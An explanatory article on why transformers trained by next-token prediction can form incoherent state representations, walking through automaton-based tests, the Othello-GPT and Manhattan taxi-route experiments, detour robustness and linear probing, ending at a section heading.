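# Incoherent State Representations in Transformers and Why They Fail on New Tasks

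## Sequences, states and what a transformer stores

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. Transformers run most of today's chatbots, and researchers also train small ones on board games, driving directions and the orbits of planets. Each of these sequences records changes in some domain, such as moves on a chessboard or a car's turns through a city. At every point in the sequence, the board or the car is in some *state*, meaning everything about the present situation that determines which continuations are possible. A domain's states and the rules by which actions change them make up a *world model*. People also use that phrase for the internal version of these states and rules that a network uses.

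A network that predicts such sequences well may or may not represent the state coherently. Its representation is incoherent if it treats the same state differently depending on how it was reached, treats different states as the same, or updates the state incorrectly after a move. These flaws are easy to miss because the network can still do very well on sequences like those in its training data. They often appear only when someone reuses the network for a related task, such as finding a route around a closed street.

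### Tokens, layers and a very long memory

The symbols in the sequence are *tokens*. In a chatbot a token is a word or part of a word, and in a chess model it might be a move. During training, the network takes the beginning of a sequence and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. This is next-token prediction, and it covers whole sequences too. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out, the probability of a sequence is just a product of next-token probabilities:

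P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

This formula has no term for a board or a street, so any representation of the board has to arise as a by-product of predicting the tokens correctly.

A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is called the *residual stream*. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and a feedforward block, which works on each position separately. The stream at layer *l* is the stream at layer *l* − 1 plus the outputs of both blocks. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the latest token into probabilities for the next token.

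*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes attention, the part that matters most here, as a matching process. The current position produces a "query" for a certain kind of information, and each earlier position produces a "key" that describes what it contains. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's content attention copies into the current stream. Attention can copy from any earlier token, however far back it is.

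Compare this with the older recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and keeps a single internal state, sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ), where xₜ is the newest token. Anything about the past that will matter later has to fit into s. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, point out that a transformer keeps the whole history instead and often puts off choosing what is relevant until it needs it. They insist that looking up old tokens is a different thing from maintaining an up-to-date state, and they have a nice example. Asked to think of a number between 1 and 100, Google's Gemini 3 (Fast) answered "lower" to a guess of 60, "lower" to 41, and then "higher" to 70. All of its earlier answers were still available to it. (Other models may well get this particular game right, as they acknowledge.)

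Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that next-token training puts no inherent pressure on a transformer to compress the past into one compact state with consistent update rules, because self-attention lets it look up earlier parts of the sequence as needed. The transformer can instead learn shortcuts that fit the training data but generalize poorly. Some transformers do learn a compact, consistent state, even though neither the architecture nor the training objective requires it.

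### An agent on a line of five positions

In a toy world, an agent stands on a line of five positions, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, and starts at position 3. The three tokens are L (one step left), R (one step right) and stay. The agent can't walk off either end.

| Position now | After L | After R | After stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | illegal | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
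| 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | illegal | 5 |

This is a *deterministic finite automaton* (DFA), a finite set of states with a fixed rule that gives the next state for each state and token. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) judge a trained network against a DFA, which they treat as the "true world". They formally define a DFA by its states, tokens, transition rule (here, the table), start state (position 3) and accepting states (all five positions). Illegal moves lead to a sixth, rejecting state that cannot be left.

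A *prefix* is the sequence seen so far. The prefixes "R, stay" and "L, R, R" are different, but both leave the agent at position 4, so the same continuations, or *suffixes*, are legal after both. For example, "R, stay, L" is legal after either prefix, and "R, R" is illegal after either because the second R would run off the end. The prefix "stay" leaves the agent at position 3. All three tokens are legal next moves there, just as they are at position 4, but "R, R" is legal too. Positions 3 and 4 are therefore different states, but you have to look two moves ahead to tell them apart.

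A recurrent network could track the position by storing one number and updating it with each token. A transformer can compute the position without a running state. In any legal sequence, the position equals 3 plus the number of Rs minus the number of Ls, so an attention block can count each R as +1, each L as −1 and each stay as 0, and average these values over the whole history. The average and the sequence length together give the position. Mozer and colleagues describe more generally how, for some update rules, a long chain of updates collapses into a single function of the start state and all the tokens.

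In some worlds, the updates do not collapse, and the new state depends on the old one. Because information in a transformer only flows upward through the layers, each new state has to sit in a higher layer than the last, and eventually the network runs out of layers. However, Mozer and colleagues also cite a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that a depth proportional to the logarithm of the sequence length is enough for any DFA. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and training might never find them.

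Teoh and colleagues define a *belief state* as a summary of the past that supports the same predictions about the whole future as the full history does. If the agent on the line picks its legal moves at random, its position is a belief state. If it tends to repeat its last move, its position still determines which moves are possible but not how likely each one is, so the belief state must also include the last move. A good predictor can therefore be right to give different probabilities after two prefixes that reach the same position, but it should treat the same moves as legal after both.

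### What makes a state representation coherent

A coherent state representation meets three conditions. It treats histories that end in the same state alike, such as "R, stay" and "L, R, R". It keeps different states distinct even when they allow the same next tokens, as positions 3 and 4 do. It also updates correctly after each move, so the token L leads from the representation of position 4 to that of position 3.

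Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, explain why a test needs to check both whether a model "respects" state and whether it "distinguishes" state. A network that gives the same output for every input respects state perfectly but is useless. A network that represents every history differently never mixes up two positions, but it also fails to treat two routes to the same position as equivalent.

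It makes sense to check a network's updates separately because researchers can only test a sample of histories. A network that sorted *every* possible history into the right state would also get every update right, since a history plus one more token is another history. But a network that is right on the sampled histories can still be wrong one move later or on longer sequences.

A network may contain a representation without using it. Its activations could record the agent's position perfectly while the layers that choose the next token rely on other information. A network may also use a representation unreliably. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found this in a taxi-route model that had an accurate internal map but did not reliably track its own location.

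### When a network has "learned a world model"

In arguments about world models, it often isn't clear what people disagree about. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, try to fix this with a definition that experiments can check. In their setup, observation turns a world W into input data, the first part of the network turns the data into activations, and the rest turns the activations into an output. The activations contain a world model if a simple function, typically a linear one, can compute a simplified state of the world from them. In their illustration, the world is a real living room with a robot vacuum cleaner in it, and the simplified state is the robot's position on a floor plan.

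The read-out function must be simple because an unrestricted one could do all the computing itself, and then almost any network would qualify.

Li and colleagues add conditions to screen out trivial cases. The world model is *learned* only if an equally simple function could not recover the same information from the raw input. It is *emergent* only if an equally simple function could not recover that information from the output, since a network whose task is to report the state will represent the state. It is *causal* if it helps determine the network's output. Their example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained on Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked whether a review was positive or negative. The network wrote negative text when the researchers held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one.

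The five-position line shows why the "learned" condition matters. Position there is 3 plus the number of Rs minus the number of Ls, which is already a linear function of the raw tokens. Recovering the position from a transformer's activations with a linear function would therefore be almost no evidence of what the transformer had learned. If the rules instead allowed the agent to walk into a wall and stay where it is, the sum would no longer always give the position. After "L, L, L, R" the agent would be at position 2, while the sum gives 1. Recovering the position linearly from activations would then be meaningful evidence of what the transformer had learned.

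The definition is deliberately based on a network's internals, not its accuracy. A program could keep perfect track of tic-tac-toe games using a lookup table of move sequences, but Li and colleagues see no point in saying that it has a model of the game. By contrast, the 2024 paper by Vafa and colleagues defines recovery of a world model entirely by the sequences that the network accepts. Both definitions seem useful, because we can judge whether a network is reliable from its behavior, and studying its internals helps explain why.

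Li and colleagues acknowledge, though, that the definition covers only the representation of a state and leaves the effects of actions to later work. A network could therefore meet all of their conditions and still update its state badly. They also allow approximate matches, in which case a network may combine a partial world model with rules of thumb.

### Probes, interventions and fine-tuning

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read a property, such as the agent's position, from a network's activations while the network stays unchanged. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, warns that a probe can score fairly well even on the activations of a randomized network, so the score needs to be compared with a baseline. A successful probe also doesn't show whether the network uses the property.

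An *intervention* is an edit to the activations, made to test whether the output changes as expected. In the line example, a researcher could copy the activations from a run that ends at position 5 into a run that ends at position 4. If the network uses these activations to track position, the probability of R should fall sharply.

*Fine-tuning* means training an already trained network a little further, usually on a small dataset for a new task. Vafa and colleagues used it as a test in their 2025 paper, because the way a network extends a few examples to new inputs shows how it groups inputs. Suppose the new task is to say whether the agent's position is an even number. A network that organizes its inputs by position should give the same answer after "R, stay" as after "L, R, R", even if only one of those sequences was in the new data.

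### Legal moves and disorderly states

A sequence model can pass the obvious test, predicting legal moves, without recovering the structure that determines which moves are legal. In a 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes in Manhattan. Nearly 100% of the turns the models predicted were legal, but by the paper's other tests the models were far from having recovered the street map.

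The line shows how that can happen. A model whose top prediction is always "stay" never makes an illegal move, yet it keeps no record of the position. A model that picks L, R or stay at random also keeps no record, and if all five positions are equally common, it makes a legal move 87% of the time. On a line of 1,000 positions, the same model makes a legal move 99.93% of the time, still without tracking the position, because only the two end positions rule out any move.

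## Testing for state through a model's continuations

Counting illegal moves is a poor test of whether a model tracks state. For example, when an agent moves along a long line, a model that ignores the agent's position makes almost no illegal moves. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues proposed stricter tests that compare whole continuations. These tests need only a model's outputs, so they also work on models whose activations are unavailable. The researchers used prompts to run a version of the tests on GPT-4.

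### Recovering a DFA

The tests start from a definition of success. Suppose the true rules form a DFA. For each state q, let T(q) be the set of suffixes that are legal from q. For each prefix s, let M(s) be the set of suffixes that the model can generate after s, meaning that every token in the suffix gets a probability above zero when its turn comes. The model *recovers* the DFA if

M(s) = T(q) for every legal state q and every prefix s that leads to q.

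On the five-position line, for example, the model must be able to generate every route that is legal from position 4 after "R, stay", and no others. It doesn't matter how likely each route is.

Recovery is a condition on whole suffixes, but Vafa and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to a condition on single tokens. A model has *exact next-token prediction* if, after every legal prefix, it gives a token a probability above zero exactly when that token is legal. Recovery implies this because a single token is a suffix of length one. The converse also holds. If every token in a suffix is legal after the tokens before it, each one gets a probability above zero, so the model can generate the whole suffix. If the suffix contains an illegal token, the first one gets probability zero, so the model can't generate the suffix.

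Recovery is demanding because the model must be able to generate every legal sequence and must never generate an illegal one. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, cite a 1967 result by E. Mark Gold which implies that no method can guarantee recovery from sample sequences alone, even when the true rules form a DFA. We therefore shouldn't expect a perfect score from a trained network, but we do want to know how far off it is.

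### Almost exact predictions

The equivalence holds only when exactly 100% of predicted moves are legal, so a lower percentage isn't a reliable measure of how much of the state a model has recovered. Vafa and colleagues show this with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. The board has seven columns and n rows. Two players take turns dropping a disk into any column that isn't full until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The state is the number of disks in each column, and a move is illegal only if its column is full.

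A model could always give each of the seven columns a probability of 1/7. With 1,000 rows, each column holds between 0 and 1,000 disks, so there are 1,001⁷ states, or about 10²¹. No column is full in (1,000/1,001)⁷ of these states, or about 99.3%, so every move in them is legal. The model therefore predicts a legal move in over 99% of states, even though it doesn't distinguish between any of them.

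### Suffixes that separate two states

In this game, two different boards can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns, but some suffix will eventually separate them. This follows from a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s. Call two prefixes equivalent if exactly the same suffixes are legal after both. According to the theorem, a DFA can describe a set of sequences if and only if the prefixes fall into a finite number of equivalence classes, and the smallest such DFA has one state for each class. So for any two states of that DFA, some suffix is legal from one and illegal from the other.

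Vafa and colleagues base two definitions on this. The *interior* of a pair of states is the set of suffixes legal from both. The *boundary* of state q₁ against state q₂ is the set of suffixes that are legal from q₁ but become illegal from q₂ only at their last token.

Positions 2 and 3 on the line both allow L, R and stay as the next token. Of the nine two-token suffixes, eight are legal from both positions, so they belong to the interior. The exception, "L, L", takes the agent from position 3 to position 1 but runs off the end from position 2, so it is in the boundary of 3 against 2. The suffix "L, L, R" also separates the two positions, but it isn't in the boundary because "L, L" already does. The order of the states matters. The boundary of 2 against 3 contains "R, R, R", which takes the agent from 2 to 5 but runs off the end from 3.

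(Since the agent can stay put as often as it likes, "stay, L, L" and "stay, stay, L, L" also belong to the boundary of 3 against 2, and so on forever. In practice, a tester has to stop at some length.)

An interior can be very large. Vafa and colleagues give an example of two cumulative Connect-4 boards for which the shortest separating suffix has four moves, while about 8.8 × 10²⁷ suffixes of 29 moves fail to separate them. A test that uses only next moves, or a random sample of suffixes, will mostly draw from the interior, where a model that confuses the two boards makes no mistakes.

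### Precision and recall at the boundary

A model has boundaries of its own. For two prefixes s₁ and s₂, the model's boundary contains the suffixes that it can generate after s₁ but not after s₂, again cut off at the first token that makes the difference. Write Bₘ(s₁, s₂) for the model's boundary and Bₜ(q₁, q₂) for the true boundary of the states that the two prefixes reach. Vafa and colleagues compare them with two ratios:

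recall = |Bₜ(q₁, q₂) ∩ (M(s₁) ∖ M(s₂))| / |Bₜ(q₁, q₂)|

precision = |Bₘ(s₁, s₂) ∩ (T(q₁) ∖ T(q₂))| / |Bₘ(s₁, s₂)|

The vertical bars mean the number of suffixes in a set, ∩ keeps what two sets have in common, and ∖ removes the second set's members from the first. Recall is the share of the true differences between the states that the model gets right. Precision is the share of the model's differences that are true.

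Suppose a model handles position 2 correctly but behaves at position 3 as if the agent were at position 4. When 2 is compared against 3 using suffixes of up to three tokens, the true boundary contains only "R, R, R". The model can generate that suffix after a prefix that reaches 2 but not after one that reaches 3, so its recall is 1. The model's boundary consists of "R, R", "stay, R, R" and "R, stay, R", all of which are actually legal from both positions, so its precision is 0.

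*Sequence compression* tests the model on two prefixes that reach the same state. These have no true boundary, so recall is undefined and any difference the model makes between them is an error. Precision is 1 if the model's boundary is empty and 0 if it contains any suffix. *Sequence distinction* tests the model on prefixes that reach different states, and Vafa and colleagues report both precision and recall for it. The model that ignores the Connect-4 board passes every compression test but has a distinction recall of 0.

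### Running the tests

The definitions don't work on a transformer if taken literally, because its output layer gives every token a nonzero probability, so the model can generate any sequence. Vafa and colleagues therefore say that the model accepts a suffix only if every token in it gets a probability above a threshold ε, normally 0.01. They check only a sample of suffixes, because the number of suffixes grows exponentially with length and checking them all is impossible.

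For the board game Othello, the test starts by simulating 1,000 random games and picking a board that at least two of them reached. The moves leading up to that board in two different games are the prefixes. The model then plays on from the first prefix to the end of the game 30 times, using only tokens above the threshold, and is given the same 30 continuations after the second prefix. If any token in these continuations now falls below the threshold, the pair scores 0. The compression score is the average over many states.

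For taxi routes, a state is an intersection and a destination. They pick the state first, then find two prefixes of the same length that lead to it by walking backwards through the street map.

The distinction test also requires an estimate of the true boundary. To estimate it, Vafa and colleagues check all five-move continuations on the street map and sample 30 legal ways to finish the game in Othello.

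Checking only 30 continuations can overstate a model's performance, since more samples could only reveal more failures. Even so, the compression test is strict. Thirty continuations of 30 moves contain 900 tokens, and if each token had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of falling below the threshold, a pair would pass only about 41% of the time. One of the taxi models scored 100% on compression when the researchers checked single next tokens, but 50% when they checked full continuations. Vafa and colleagues take this as a reason to use long continuations. That seems right, but a model that groups its prefixes correctly and makes occasional errors later in a continuation would show the same drop.

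### Two Othello networks

In Othello, two players place disks on an 8 × 8 board and flip each other's disks. Kenneth Li and other researchers had already trained two transformers to predict Othello moves, one on games from championships and one on synthetic games. The two looked about equally good on older tests, which measured how often the top prediction was legal and how well a probe could read the board from the activations. They look very different on the tests of Vafa and colleagues:

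| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on synthetic games comes close to recovering the rules, but the one trained on championship games does no better on compression than a network with random weights.

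I̶t̶ would be too quick to conclude that the championship network has no idea of the board.

Championship players rarely make bad moves, so a network that predicts them well gives legal blunders a very low probability, and the test then counts those blunders as rejected. Balogh and Jelasity argue more generally that next-token training on expert games doesn't let a network tell illegal moves from bad ones. The opening may also indicate who is playing and what they tend to do next. An accurate network could then give the same move a probability of 1.2% after one opening and 0.8% after another that leads to the same board, and one such move is enough for the pair to fail the test.

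In a separate experiment that did not use the threshold, Vafa and colleagues had each network play its top move at every turn, but with some probability they replaced that move with a *detour*, either a random legal move or the legal move the network ranked lowest. They measured the share of games that stayed legal to the end. With no detours, both networks always succeeded. With a 1% chance of a random detour at each move, the championship network's success rate fell to 66%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 5%. The synthetic network stayed at 96% or above for both kinds of detour, even when half of the moves were detours.

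An Othello game lasts about 60 moves, so at the 1% rate more than half of the games should have had no detour. Most of the championship network's games with a detour must therefore have gone wrong, often after a single unexpected move. This is evidence that the network doesn't apply the rules outside expert play, and it is much better evidence than the compression score. The comparison between the networks is a little unfair, though, because the synthetic games used to train the other network already included strange positions.

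### How much depends on the threshold

Vafa and colleagues repeated their tests with other thresholds on the taxi models. For the model trained on random walks through Manhattan, the results were:

| Threshold ε | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

With a high threshold, the model rejects many legal moves that are merely unlikely. With a very low one, it accepts almost anything, so it compresses well but can hardly distinguish states. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model is incoherent at every threshold, and also when they accept a model's top few tokens instead. That conclusion holds up, but the same model scores 0.46 at one threshold and 0.79 at another, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either. Balogh and Jelasity call the threshold ad hoc, and their own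 test avoids it by searching for chess games in which the model's chosen move is illegal.

*What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?* (2024) contains a more basic objection. A language model is a probability distribution and a formal language is a set, so any test based on accepting and rejecting forces the model into the role of a classifier. The alternative it uses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution p that produced the data and the model's distribution q:

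KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x))

The sum runs over all sequences x and is zero only if the two distributions agree. Computing it requires an automaton with known probabilities but no threshold. It weights each sequence by how often it occurs, so errors on rare sequences, where incoherent state tends to show up, barely affect the total.

*Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models*, by Laufer and Kleinberg, keeps both halves of the original test but measures each by degree. A model matches a DFA if its behavior after prefixes that reach the same state diverges by at most ε, and if prefixes that reach different states change the probability of the relevant suffixes by at least δ. Here ε is a tolerance for divergence rather than a probability cutoff for tokens, so a drop in a move's probability from 1.2% to 0.8% has very little effect. A perfect predictor could still score poorly in a world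 where the state determines which moves are legal but not how likely each one is.

### Unknown rules and hidden causes

The tests also require a world with finitely many states. Brackets nested to any depth, for example, don't meet this requirement, because the number of open brackets to remember has no limit. Vafa and colleagues call the requirement their main limitation and suspect that the core ideas carry over to richer worlds. That is plausible, because "the same suffixes are legal after both prefixes" makes sense for any set of sequences, even one with infinitely many equivalence classes.

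A bigger practical problem is that the tester must already know the true rules to find two prefixes that reach the same state. This is easy in Othello but infeasible in many scientific domains where people want a model to discover the rules. Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade (2026), in *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models*, instead extract an automaton from the model's outputs. Their algorithm starts with a single state and adds another whenever it finds a suffix that separates two prefixes it had grouped together.

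The researchers tried this on transformers trained on 11 simple languages. One of these was parity, the set of strings of 0s and 1s with an odd number of 1s, which needs only two states. From an imperfectly trained transformer, the algorithm extracted a much larger automaton, even though every string the transformer had generated was correct. The transformer was treating equivalent prefixes differently, a compression failure that the algorithm detected without using the true rules. By comparing the extracted automaton with the true one, the researchers could list specific strings that the transformer would get wrong. The method needs a cutoff for which tokens count as possible, and it is slow when there are many states. Poorly trained models typically had thousands of states, and the algorithm slowed sharply after finding about 1,000.

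None of these methods can locate the fault inside a network. If a model accepts a suffix after one prefix but rejects it after another that reaches the same state, it may have represented the two prefixes as different states. It may also have represented them identically and updated the state incorrectly ten moves later, or tracked the state correctly throughout while the layers that choose the next token relied on something else. All of these faults can produce the same outputs. Beckmann and colleagues argue that the taxi model's low compression score comes mainly from errors during long continuations, since its activations put both prefixes at the correct intersection even when the pair fails the test.

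## The Manhattan taxi experiment: legal routes that fail after detours

The taxi models mentioned so far come from an experiment in which Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on driving directions, without showing them a map, and tested whether they would recover the streets of Manhattan. The models gave very good directions, but two of the three usually failed after even one unexpected turn.

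### Routes, tokens and models

The true world in this experiment is a street network with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A street here is a stretch of road leading from one intersection to the next. Each street has one of eight compass labels (N, NE, E and so on), and no intersection has two exits with the same label. The typical intersection has two exits.

Each training sequence consists of an origin token, a destination token, one compass direction per move, and an end token, which is legal only at the destination. After the origin, no token gives the car's location, so a model has to work it out from the directions. A state is a pair of current intersection and destination, and there are about 21 million of them.

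The routes themselves are artificial. The city's taxi records from early 2014 say where each ride began and ended, and Vafa and colleagues computed the routes in between. They built three training sets:

- *Shortest paths* contains the shortest route between each pickup and dropoff.
- *Noisy shortest paths* imitates traffic. The researchers added random amounts to the lengths of the streets, found the shortest routes again, and did this 50 times.
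- *Random walks* doesn't use the taxi records at all. Each route starts at a random intersection and takes random legal turns for 3 to 100 moves, and wherever it stops becomes the destination.

The researchers trained a small and a large transformer on each set, both using the design of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. For each set, they analyzed the model that did better on held-out routes.

| Training routes | Sequences | Tokens | Parameters | Passes over the data |
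|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 120 million | 89.3 million | until overfitting |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 1.7 billion | 1.5 billion | 5 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 4.7 billion | 1.5 billion | 1 |

These models are from 2024, and the one trained on random walks probably needed more training. Teoh and colleagues later used the same random walks and found that performance had not converged after one pass.

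### Good directions and poor state scores

The researchers first tested each model on pairs of origins and destinations that were not in its training data, always taking the most likely next token. Between 96% and 99% of the resulting routes were valid. The shortest-path model found the true shortest route 97% of the time, and 94% of the noisy-path model's routes were the shortest under at least one of the traffic patterns. A linear probe on the last layer's activations also identified the current intersection most of the time.

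The tests of compression and distinction gave a different picture:

| Model | Legal next turns | State probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

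(The scores of 1.00 for legal turns are rounded. No model was perfect.)

The low distinction scores of the first two models are hard to interpret, for the same reason as those of the championship Othello network. A network that has learned to give only shortest routes would reject most legal turns even if it had a perfect map. The compression test is also harder for these two models because its prefixes come from random walks, which are very unlike shortest routes.

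That explanation does not apply to the random-walk model. In a random walk, the probability of each next turn depends only on the current intersection, the destination and the number of moves so far. The two prefixes in a compression test share all three, so a perfect predictor would give identical probabilities after both and score 1.00. The model's score of 0.50 is therefore a real shortfall, even if the strictness of the test exaggerates it.

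The exact scores are less reliable than the ranking. The paper's first version, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit* (2024), reported higher compression scores for all three models (0.19, 0.07 and 0.68), but their order was the same.

### Drawing the map that a model implies

To make the errors visible, Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the street map that each model's routes imply. They picked 6,400 random pairs of intersections that a car could travel between in under 100 moves and sampled one route per pair from the model. The reconstruction starts with every intersection in its real position and no streets. It then follows each route from its origin, one direction at a time:

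1. If the new map already has a street in that direction, follow it.
2. If it doesn't, and the intersection already has the maximum number of exits, give up on the route.
3. If there is room and the real map has a street in that direction, add the real street and follow it.
4. If the real map has no such street, invent one. It may lead to any intersection within a set distance, and the algorithm picks the one from which it can follow the most remaining directions before getting into trouble again.
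5. If the route ends somewhere other than its destination, count it as a failure.

In the main version, an intersection can have at most four exits, which is the true maximum, and a street can span at most half a mile. The method favors the model by starting with the real intersections, using a real street whenever one fits, and otherwise adding the false street most consistent with the rest of the route. Routes that follow only real streets to their destination never add a false one.

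Even so, the random-walk model's map was incoherent. Some streets pointed the wrong way, such as one labeled northwest that headed east, and others would have needed flyovers to cross other streets. The algorithm also failed to fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes. Allowing eight exits or streets of up to a mile reduced the failures, but the maps were still incoherent.

Random pairs are harder than the ones the models trained on. Beckmann and colleagues calculated that the median distance between origin and destination was 32 moves in this test but 9 in the random-walk training data, because a random walk can be long without getting far. So the share of valid routes fell from over 95% to between 65% and 80%, depending on the model. But Vafa and colleagues also drew maps from 50,000 routes between pairs like those in training, and those maps looked similar.

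The method does put the models at a disadvantage in one way, because it never removes an invented street from the map. If only 2% of those 50,000 routes contained an illegal turn, 1,000 routes could each add one or more false streets to a map with fewer than 10,000 real ones. The drawing shows how many different errors a model makes rather than how often it makes them, so a viewer could easily conclude, mistakenly, that most of its turns are wrong.

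A model with the right map could also produce invalid routes by making occasional mistakes. To test this explanation, the researchers took a set of valid routes and changed one direction to a random one in 20% of them, because about 20% of the random-walk model's routes were invalid. The map drawn from the resulting set had some false streets but was much closer to the real Manhattan than the map drawn from the model's routes.

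The comparison is probably stricter than it looks, because the corrupted routes likely contained illegal turns more often than the model's did. When Beckmann and colleagues generated 20,000 new routes in the same way, the model reached its destination on 81% of them and made an illegal turn on only 8.5%, so many of its invalid routes must have stayed on real streets but ended in the wrong place or run too long. The corrupted routes still gave a better map, so the model's errors aren't isolated random slips.

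### Forcing a detour

The detour test measures whether these findings matter to someone who wants directions. As in Othello, the detours are either random (any legal turn) or adversarial (the legal turn the model ranks lowest). The researchers always leave the car a way to reach its destination in under 100 moves, so a model that tracked its position on a correct map could recover every time.

The table gives the percentage of valid routes at each detour probability:

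| Model | Type of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | random | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | random | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | random | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |
| Shortest paths | adversarial | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | adversarial | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | adversarial | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

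In the 1% column, the shortest-path model seems to have failed on nearly every route where a detour happened, even though most of those routes would have had only one. Its training routes average about 38 moves, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each move, roughly 68% of similar routes would have none. That is close to the model's overall success rate, which was 69% with random detours and 66% with adversarial ones.

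The random-walk model is far more robust. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* reports that detours "caused all the navigation models to fail", but that is too strong, because the random-walk model did no worse when 10% of its turns were detours. As in Othello, though, the test favors the model with the more random training data, since a route full of random detours looks much like a random walk. For the other two models, a single wrong turn can produce a history unlike anything in their training data.

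The variety of the training routes seems to matter more than the amount of training. The noisy-path model was the same size as the random-walk model and processed more tokens in total (about 8.4 billion over five passes, compared with 4.7 billion), but it was about as fragile as the much smaller shortest-path model.

The 51% figure is uncertain because its standard error is 5 percentage points, which implies a sample of only about 100 routes. Beckmann and colleagues ran the same adversarial test on 10,000 pairs and got 64%, with the model making an illegal turn on 26% of the routes and stopping in the wrong place on 11%. More training may help, since a next-token model that Teoh and colleagues trained for six passes reached 85% with random detours at the 75% rate, compared with 74% in the original experiment.

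### From bad routes to a bad map

Vafa and colleagues argue that the models must have incoherent maps, because the models' routes don't fit the true street map and random errors can't explain the mismatch. They describe the failures on detours as "a consequence of their incoherent world models".

The first part is supported, since none of the three models recovered Manhattan by the paper's definition. The last part is a claim about what causes the failures, and outputs alone can't establish it. A model could make an illegal turn because its map is wrong or because it has the wrong location on a correct map.

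Suppose a network has a perfect map, but after 60 moves its activations put the car three blocks from its true location. Its next few turns would all be legal from the wrong location, but some would be impossible from the true one. To fit the rest of the route, the reconstruction would need an extra street across those three blocks. After a few hundred such position errors, the reconstructed map would be full of flyovers, even though the network's own map is correct.

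The corrupted routes rule out one-off slips, but they don't test errors that carry over from one move to the next. Changing one direction in a valid route leaves the later turns as they were, and those turns still make sense from the next intersection on the original route. The algorithm can usually repair the damage by adding one short street with the wrong label. A network that has the wrong location can keep giving directions from the wrong place, which damages the map much more.

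The shortest-path model may also have trouble working out the car's location after a detour. It finds a valid route for 99% of new pairs, so it could probably complete many of its failed routes if someone entered the intersection after the detour as a new origin. The intersection and destination would be the same, but the model would get the location from a single token instead of an unusual series of turns. This is only a guess about one model, and testing it would require examining the activations, as Beckmann and colleagues did for the random-walk model.

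## Reading state from activations and testing whether it is used

Probes and interventions can help show whether a model had the wrong state or failed to use the right one. The best-known network studied this way is Othello-GPT. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used that name in *Emergent World Representations* for the two Othello networks that Vafa and colleagues later tested.

### A probing study, step by step

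Othello-GPT has eight layers, and its residual stream holds 512 numbers at each move. Its 60 tokens are the squares where a player can place a disk, and it never sees a board. A full probing study of such a network has six steps:

1. Run the network on many games and save the 512 numbers after some layer at each move. An ordinary Othello program works out what was really on each square at that moment.
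2. For each square, fit a probe that predicts its contents from the saved numbers. A linear probe computes softmax(Wx), where x holds the activations, W has one row of weights per possible answer, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. A nonlinear probe adds a small hidden layer, so it can combine the numbers in more complicated ways.
3. Test the probe on games it hasn't seen. It's best to split the data by game, because successive positions in one game share most of their disks.
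4. Repeat everything on an untrained network, as a baseline.
5. Check how well a predictor does from a simple summary of the input, with no network at all.
6. Edit the activations until the probe reports a different state, and see whether the network's output changes to match.

Most studies skip the fifth step. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the score from the simple summary the *floor* and the best score possible from the full input the *ceiling*. The gap between them is the *headroom*, and a probe's score means little until you know how much of it the probe recovers:

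share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In Othello, a probe could in principle reach 100% accuracy, because the moves determine the board. On the five-position line, a baseline summary that counts the Ls and Rs already reaches 100%, so a probe can't improve on it.

### Finding and editing Othello-GPT's board

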